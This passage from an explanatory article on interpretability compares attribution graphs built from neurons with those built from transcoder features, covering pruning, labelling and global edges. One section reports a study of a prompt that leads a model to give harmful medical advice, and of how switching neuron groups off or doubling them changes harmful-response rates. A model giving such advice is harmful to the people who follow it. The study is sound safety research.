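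The interventions are better evidence. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made it name the capitals of other states. A single neuron in layer 23, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, could flip the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Still, the team chose how strongly to change each group from a range of −4 to 4 times its normal activation, and some of these changes are much larger than any the model would normally produce.

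### The case for learned features

A small neuron circuit can still be hard to understand, since many of its neurons may be polysemantic. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use features from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features can replace the layer's neurons.

Transcoder features also make the edges more exact. SAE features in different layers have MLP layers between them, and these affect signals nonlinearly. Transcoder features replace those layers. If the attention patterns are also fixed, a feature's value before its activation function is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains for a model that also processes images.

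Ameisen and colleagues go further with cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature can contribute directly to the output of every later MLP layer. When several layers of an ordinary model pass along the same information, the graph contains a long chain of similar nodes, which a single cross-layer feature can replace. They report that this made circuits smaller and easier to interpret, enough to justify the considerable compute needed to train the transcoders. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

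The features only approximate the model. When the largest transcoder for the small model replaced all of its MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the model was more than 80% confident. The graphs add an error node wherever the features don't reproduce the model's computation exactly, so that the final output matches the original's. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graphs don't explain any computation inside them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that the corrected model matches the original only on the prompt used to calculate the errors.

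Neurons don't need error nodes or extra training. Arora and colleagues also object that Ameisen and colleagues never reported how their tracing method performs with neurons in place of transcoder features, a comparison that would show how much the features help. Ameisen and colleagues note that the method could use MLP neurons instead and still give useful insights.

The subject-verb results don't settle this argument because they compare neurons with SAE features, not cross-layer transcoders. They also measure how many units a circuit needs, not how well a person can understand them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A fair comparison would trace the same prompts in the same model with neurons and with cross-layer transcoders, then test how well people can predict the effects of new interventions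 from each graph.

The tools for building attribution graphs are better for features than for neurons. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced free code for building feature graphs, which it says "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Neuronpedia displays the graphs, and its page on circuit research covers replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

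### Describing what activates a neuron and what it promotes

Even a correct graph needs labels. Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar features into "supernodes" and mostly labelled them by hand. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

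*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for neurons. It describes every neuron in a graph with two lists of numbers for each prompt. The input attributions measure how much each token in the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation. The output contributions measure how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of each likely next token. The input attributions are similar to N2G's importance scores, but they are computed with gradients instead of masking. N2G has no equivalent of the output contributions.

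Both lists can include entries far from the token where the neuron is active. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain activations well only in the first three layers. On the output side, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time, so a neuron's effect on the next token can be a poor guide to what it does.

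ADAG then groups neurons that have similar inputs and similar outputs. It calculates the cosine similarity of each pair's input lists and of their output lists, sets negative values to 0 and takes the harmonic mean. Here are three invented pairs:

| Pair | Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | ADAG's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cue, same effect | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
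| Same cue, unrelated effect | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Same cue, opposite effect | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |

Two neurons that respond to "Dallas" will therefore be in separate groups if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. N2G could give both the same graph. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with about 10% for a standard clustering method. However, the groups aren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19, while perfectly distinct groups would score 1. The user also has to choose the number of groups.

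Finally, language models write one description of what activates each group and another of what it promotes. ADAG scores these as OpenAI's method does, by the correlation between simulated and true values. On eight groups that people had assembled by hand, the average scores were as follows:

| Description | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| What the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

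The language model had an advantage because its score is for the best of 20 attempts. The comparison suggests that automatic descriptions are good enough to use, but not that language models understand the groups better than people do.

On the Dallas question, the full pipeline recovered meaningful groups without anyone selecting neurons. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group that promotes the first token of a capital city's name changed the top answer to "Texas". Most other groups had little effect when switched off individually.

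Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes leads the model to give harmful medical advice. They traced about 150 variations of the prompt and divided the neurons into 20 groups. They switched each group off or doubled its activations while the model answered the original prompt. When no group was changed, 28% of responses were harmful. The correlation in the table shows whether variations in which a group had more attribution also tended to produce more harmful advice.

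| Group | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Response to a critical word | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The correlation and the intervention agree for the first two groups but give opposite results for the next two. More attribution to the "medication safety deflection" group went with less harmful advice, which fits its label, but switching the group off eliminated the harmful advice. Strengthening this group to make the model safer, as the label and the correlation suggest, would probably have had the opposite effect on this prompt.

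One reason may be that the attribution covers only the first token of the response, while the intervention affects the whole response. Arora and colleagues also think the "urgent medication reminders" group mainly helps the model follow instructions of any kind. The 28% depends on the judge, since the original study of this prompt used a different judge and reported 5.5%.

### Attribution graphs and neuron graphs compared

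Attribution graphs can show neurons acting together, as well as a neuron's effect on the output. In an earlier example, three neurons each had an activation of 4 on "social security", too weak to appear in any of their neuron graphs. If a later neuron computes ReLU(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 10), its activation on the phrase is 2, with an edge of 4 from each of the three. Switching off any one of them reduces its activation to 0. An attribution graph for a text containing the phrase would show all three edges, while N2G's graphs would make the three neurons appear unrelated to it.

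Attribution graphs are much less general than N2G's neuron graphs. A neuron graph predicts activations on any text, while an attribution graph normally describes one prompt. The graph for Dallas makes no prediction about a question on Chicago, and attribution graphs have no obvious counterpart to N2G's precision and recall. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, produces even narrower graphs, each explaining one feature at one position and one generation step.

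Ameisen and colleagues tried to find connections that hold across prompts by using the fixed weights between features. The problem is that millions of features share the same vector, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Their remedy is to multiply each weight by how active the source tends to be when the target is active:

global edge = weight × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

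where E is the average over many texts. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.1 becomes 2 if the source's average activation, weighted by the target's, is 20. This produced connections that were much easier to interpret. But as Ameisen and colleagues point out, the result depends heavily on co-activation, so some strong edges have very small weights behind them. The graph then begins to resemble a co-activation graph, with the same risk of mistaking a common cause for a contribution.

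Even a single short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but this often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* starts with only the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory.

Pruning can also discard neurons that matter. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept only neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total being explained. If 150 neurons contributed 0.4% each, all of them would be discarded, even though together they would account for 60% of the total. N2G's importance threshold can likewise discard tokens whose effects are small individually but add up.

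The choice of what to explain also matters. In the same experiment, the total was the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron that raises the logit for "Austin" by 2 and lowers the logit for "Texas" by 2 contributes nothing to that sum, so the pruning removes it, even though it may determine which answer the model gives. Tracing the difference between the two logits, as in the subject-verb task, would give this neuron a contribution of 4, but this requires knowing in advance which two answers to compare.
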